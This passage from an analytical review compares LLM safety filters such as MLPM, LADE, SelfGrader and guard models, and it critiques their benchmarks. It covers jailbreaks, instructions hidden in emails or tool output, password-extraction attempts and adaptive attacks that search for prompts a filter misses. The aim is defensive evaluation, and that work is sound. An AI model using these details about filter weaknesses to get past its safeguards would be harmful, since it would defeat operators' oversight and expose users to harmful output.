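As published, the first formula lacks the minus signs, so it would make the farther class more probable. The second formula has no constant term, so with positive weights it would give every prompt a score of at least 0.5. The working filter presumably adds a constant or uses a higher threshold. Suppose it adds −3, and three layers with weights of 3, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. The total is 1.1 and the score is 0.75, so the filter blocks the prompt at a threshold of 0.5, although the third layer alone would have passed it.

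Training penalises large weights, which leaves many layers with a weight of zero. The most useful layers were in the middle of the Mistral model and at the end of OLMo2. Combining layers raised F1 by only 0.1 to 0.9 points over the best single layer, though Chrabąszcz and colleagues picked that layer using the test results, which inflates its score.

The first formula uses plain distances, whereas the standard statistical derivation uses half the squared distance. At a single layer, both give the same verdict, but their probabilities can differ greatly. With 4,096 features, a typical Mahalanobis distance is about 64. If a prompt is 64 from the harmful centre and 65 from the safe one, plain distances give a 0.73 probability that it is harmful. Half the squared distances give a probability of about 10⁻²⁸ that it is safe. Probabilities that extreme would leave a gradient attack with almost no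 gradient to follow, as happened with some of the image classifiers. A failed attack on the final score would therefore be weak evidence of robustness.

### What the filter costs

MLPM adds very little computation because it uses vectors that the language model already computes. In timings by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, Llama took 39.5 milliseconds to process a prompt of 256 tokens, and MLPM added about 0.2 milliseconds when it used every layer. MLPM needs at most about 768 KB of memory, compared with about 16 GB for a typical guard model.

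The memory figure also shows how similar the two rules are in practice. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 features would take about 34 MB per layer, but MLPM needs about 24 KB because the two classes share one covariance, which lets it store each layer's rule as a linear head. A learned head on the same vectors would take as little memory, so the saving comes from reusing the language model, not from measuring distance.

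### MLPM against guard models

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained MLPM on WildGuardMix, a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts, and tested it on eight sets of prompts. The table gives the average F1 score on these sets. The last column is an average over seven other sets that contain only harmless prompts, such as school maths problems and programming tasks. I calculated the bottom row from the number of prompts of each kind.

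| Filter | Average F1 | Harmless prompts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MLPM on OLMo2 | 90.2 | 0.8% |
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 1.3% |
| MLPM on Llama | 88.3 | 0.8% |
| MLPM on Mistral | 87.6 | 1.1% |
| MLPM on Qwen3 | 86.0 | 0.7% |
| Granite Guardian | 85.6 | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.6 | 0.4% |
| Aegis Guard (Defensive) | 78.8 | 1.2% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 73.1 | 0.0% |
| Blocking every prompt | 70.8 | 100% |

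So a filter built from averages can match the best guard model here. But a high F1 score is easy to get on some of these sets. Two of the eight contain only harmful prompts, so a filter that blocks everything gets a perfect score. In WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, 2,000 of the 2,210 are harmful. Blocking everything would score 95.0 there, slightly more than MLPM's 94.7 on Llama.

The false-positive rates in the table were also measured on easy cases. When Chrabąszcz and colleagues made Llama refuse every WildGuardMix prompt that MLPM flagged, it gave harmful answers to 15.5 percent of harmful prompts, down from 36.2 percent, and refused 5.9 percent of harmless prompts, up from 2.5 percent. With Mistral, harmful answers fell from 78.3 to 15.9 percent and wrong refusals rose from 1.9 to 6.2 percent.

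Much of MLPM's lead over most of the guards comes from its training prompts. On Llama, its average fell from 88.3 to about 82 when Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained it on either of two other datasets, which would put it below Granite Guardian. The language model matters even more. MLPM averaged 78.3 on Llama without instruction tuning, ten points less than on the tuned version. The gap was similar on OLMo2.

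With one centre for all harmful prompts, MLPM misclassified 24 percent of the prompts about stereotypes and discrimination, but none of those about violence or cyberattacks. Giving each of 14 kinds of harm its own centre didn't help. On Llama, that version distinguished harmful from harmless WildGuardMix prompts with 82.8 percent accuracy, while the two-class version's F1 of 88.0 implies an accuracy of at least 87.9 percent on the same test set. Some categories may have had too few examples for a reliable centre.

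These tests were all static. The test sets include jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a chatbot's safety training, but nobody wrote or altered them to get past MLPM.

### MLPM against learned heads

The cleanest comparison of the rules uses only the last layer of each language model. It tests Mahalanobis distance against logistic regression, the softmax rule with two classes. Both were trained on the same prompts.

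| Language model | Mahalanobis distance, F1 | Logistic regression, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 86.3 | 84.5 |
| Mistral | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| OLMo2 | 89.4 | 86.8 |
| Qwen3 | 85.4 | 84.4 |

The distance rule led by 1.3 points on average, but the published figures for the learned baselines are too inconsistent to firmly support such a small lead. One baseline that Chrabąszcz and colleagues took from earlier work averages 82.1 on Llama in one of their tables, 84.5 in another and 86.0 in a third, apparently for the same experiment. They also didn't compare the two rules at the same false-positive rate, so one may simply be stricter than the other.

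Distance rules are appealing when labelled prompts are scarce. MLPM lost only about two to three points when trained on 1,000 prompts instead of the full set.

### When the test prompts come from somewhere new

*When Benchmarks Lie*, published in February 2026, reached the opposite conclusion about the two rules. It collects 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, about half of them malicious. For each test, it trains a classifier without one of the datasets and then measures accuracy on the missing one. (Two similar datasets count as one, so there are 17 tests.)

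Testing on a dataset left out of training is harder than the usual test, in which training and test prompts come from the same sources. A learned head on Llama ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6 percent of the time in the usual test, but only 91.2 percent of the time when the whole dataset was new. One likely reason is that prompts from the same dataset share a format and style. Eleven of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can infer the label of their prompts by recognising the source. Another classifier in the study correctly identified a prompt's dataset from the same Llama vectors 89 percent of the time.

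When whole datasets were held out, logistic regression on the last layer of Llama averaged 81.8 percent accuracy, and a Mahalanobis rule on the same layer averaged 76.0 percent. *When Benchmarks Lie* concludes that detecting malicious instructions hidden inside other text requires a learned boundary.

The averages don't show that the two rules differed in strictness, though. The Mahalanobis rule blocked 3.1 percent of the prompts in the harmless datasets and logistic regression blocked 6.8 percent, as calculated from the results for each dataset. The study also reports the share of attacks logistic regression catches at a stricter limit of 3.0 percent, which allows a much fairer comparison. The table shows the share of attacks caught, with Llama Guard 3 for reference.

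| Type of attack | Mahalanobis, 3.1% false positives | Logistic regression, 3.0% | Logistic regression, 6.8% | Llama Guard 3, 3.0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct harmful requests | 70% | 64% | 70% | 97% |
| Jailbreaks | 65% | 56% | 71% | 29% |
| Instructions hidden in emails, code or tables | 33% | 60% | 67% | 27% |
| Instructions hidden in the output of a software tool | 100% | 88% | 99% | Not tested |
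| Attempts to extract a secret password | 84% | 54% | 79% | 15% |

I calculated the Mahalanobis figures from accuracies on each dataset. Two of the datasets contain some harmless prompts, which could shift the jailbreak and email figures by up to about five points.

At nearly equal false-positive rates, the distance rule did better on every type of attack except instructions hidden in emails, code or tables. These attacks make up almost a quarter of all the prompts, enough to determine which rule scores higher on average. Without them, the distance rule would be 2.9 points ahead even at the original thresholds. For an operator choosing between the rules, the types of attack the filter will face matter more than the overall score.

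It is less clear why the distance rule failed on hidden instructions. An email with one malicious sentence is mostly an ordinary email, so its features may lie close to the harmless centre. A learned head can give more weight to the small difference that remains. But even the learned head did poorly on the larger of the two datasets of this type, ranking a malicious prompt above a harmless one only about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

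The layer and language model often mattered far more than the rule. On that same dataset, the learned head's accuracy was 63 percent with Llama's last layer and 7 percent with a middle layer. It caught 99 percent of the instructions hidden in tool output when it used Llama, but none when it used a small Qwen model. The Mahalanobis rule in this study used a single layer, so the results may understate how well MLPM works when it combines several.

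### A new dataset is not an attacker

Testing a filter on a held-out dataset measures how well it handles distribution shift, a change in the kind of input it receives. The prompts are new to the filter, but they weren't selected for getting past this filter. An attacker can keep trying prompts until one passes. A filter could catch 95 percent of the prompts in a new dataset and still fail against every attacker who has time to search for the other 5 percent.

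*When Benchmarks Lie* states that its results don't measure robustness to adaptive attackers. One of its datasets contains emails from a public contest in which people adapted their attacks to the defences they faced. Those emails are a static attack when used later against a different filter, because they weren't adapted to it.

The study also cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and hidden instructions. They argued that static tests overstate robustness, much as Tramèr and colleagues had found for image classifiers.

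### Distance to stored harmful prompts

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes LADE, a newer filter that stores individual examples instead of class centres. Its features are the probabilities that a language model assigns to 500 possible first tokens of its answer, chosen because their probabilities differ most between harmful and harmless prompts. Most of these tokens are less obvious than refusal words such as "Sorry", which on their own separated the two kinds of prompt poorly on some models.

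LADE measures the average distance from a new prompt to the five nearest stored harmful prompts, and blocks the prompt if that distance is below a threshold. It stores no harmless prompts, so it is a permissive filter of the same general kind as Stable Diffusion's. The threshold covers about 90 percent of the stored prompts, so the false-positive rate depends on where harmless prompts lie, unless the operator adjusts the threshold separately.

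In a test that used Llama 3 as the language model, LADE averaged 96.9 percent accuracy over ten sets of harmful, jailbreak and harmless prompts, compared with 94.7 percent for WildGuard and 85.2 percent for Llama Guard 4. LADE's lead over WildGuard comes entirely from one set of jailbreaks. LADE caught 78 percent of them and WildGuard caught 55 percent. Without that set, both average about 99 percent. On the three harmless sets included in the average, LADE blocked at most 0.4 percent of prompts.

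The jailbreaks in this comparison were optimised against language models or followed a fixed template, so they were not adapted to the filters. The guards also used different models from LADE, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using distance.

In a better-controlled comparison, Lee and colleagues kept the decision rule the same and took the features from six different language models. They used the same stored prompts and settings for each model and tested it with the same 50 template jailbreaks. With LADE in place, none of the jailbreaks got a harmful answer from five of the models, but 27 did from the sixth, Gemma.

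LADE was also much less accurate at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones on a Gemma model without instruction tuning (68 percent) than on the tuned version (94 percent). MLPM also depended on instruction tuning. Both filters seem to rely on the language model's own training to recognise harmful requests, and changing the final decision rule can't make up for gaps in that training.

### An adaptive test of SelfGrader

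There is an example of an adaptive test for a softmax-based filter. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask a language model to grade how malicious a prompt is on a scale from 0 to 100. The filter doesn't use the grade that the model would write. It applies a softmax to the scores of all 101 possible grades and calculates their average, weighted by probability. It then does the same for a question about how harmless the prompt is, and combines the two:

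$$s = \tfrac12\,s_{\text{malicious}} + \tfrac12\,(100 - s_{\text{harmless}})$$

A prompt with an average grade of 80 for malice and 30 for harmlessness would score 75. The filter blocks anything above 50. (The actual filter also drops the least likely grades before averaging.)

The threat model covers attackers who see only a chatbot's answers and attackers who can read the chatbot's internal scores and gradients. By default, the chatbot also serves as the guard. The most relevant test used an automated search for changes to a prompt that would make the guard allow it. The table shows the results with Llama 3 as the chatbot.

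| Guard | Attack prompts allowed | Attack prompts that got a harmful answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 47.1% | 5.7% |
| SelfDefend | 29.2% | 2.3% |
| SelfGrader | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two columns differ because Llama 3 refuses many of the prompts that reach it. The first column is the better measure of the guard, since an operator might use the guard with a less cautious chatbot.

SelfGrader's false-positive rate averaged 1.9 percent over four sets of harmless prompts. QGuard, another guard in the study, blocked every prompt in six other attack tests, but it also blocked almost all harmless prompts.

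A result of exactly zero is somewhat suspicious. Zhang and colleagues say the search looks for changes that make the guard produce an "allow" token. That suits a guard that answers "safe" or "unsafe", but SelfGrader's verdict depends on two averages over 101 grades. If the search didn't target the combined score directly, it was better suited to the other two guards than to SelfGrader.

Three other attack methods refined their prompts using feedback from the chatbot and the guard. SelfGrader again did better than its rivals, and on average attacks succeeded 40 percentage points less often against it than against Llama Guard. One of these attacks got 93 percent of its prompts past Prompt Guard, which had stopped every prompt in two of the six earlier tests. Prompt Guard's earlier scores would therefore have been a poor guide to how well it copes with an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

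Some of SelfGrader's performance comes from its decision rule. When it could give only two grades instead of 101, the share of attack prompts it allowed in the six earlier tests rose from 2.5 to 11.1 percent. The graded examples in the guard's instructions mattered more. Without them, SelfGrader allowed 70.3 percent. Its false-positive rate fell from 1.9 to 0.7 percent, so part of the change came from the guard being less strict. An operator could probably reverse some of that change by lowering the threshold.

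SelfGrader's tests don't include a distance rule. The two studies that compare a distance rule with a learned head on one language model are Chrabąszcz et al. and *When Benchmarks Lie*. Neither adapted an attack to either rule, so their results can't show which rule would better resist an attacker who knows it.

### What a deployed filter also needs

Developers who expect determined attackers put much of their effort into red-teaming, which means finding failures before the attackers do. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, went through thousands of hours of it. *When Benchmarks Lie* groups them with their 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, as defences that use red-teaming to prepare for worst-case attackers. It also cites both as work on making classifiers practical to deploy. Both preparing for attackers and making a classifier practical depend on more than the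 formula that produces the final verdict.

The formula affects how easily an operator can use red-teaming results. Suppose a filter's harmful centre is the average of 10,000 prompts, and red-teamers find 100 new ones that get through. Adding them moves the centre only about 1 percent of the way towards their average, so most will probably still get through. To block them, the operator would have to give them extra weight or their own centre. Training a learned head gives more weight to examples it misclassifies, so retraining it on the same 100 prompts can move the boundary further, at the risk of blocking more harmless prompts nearby.
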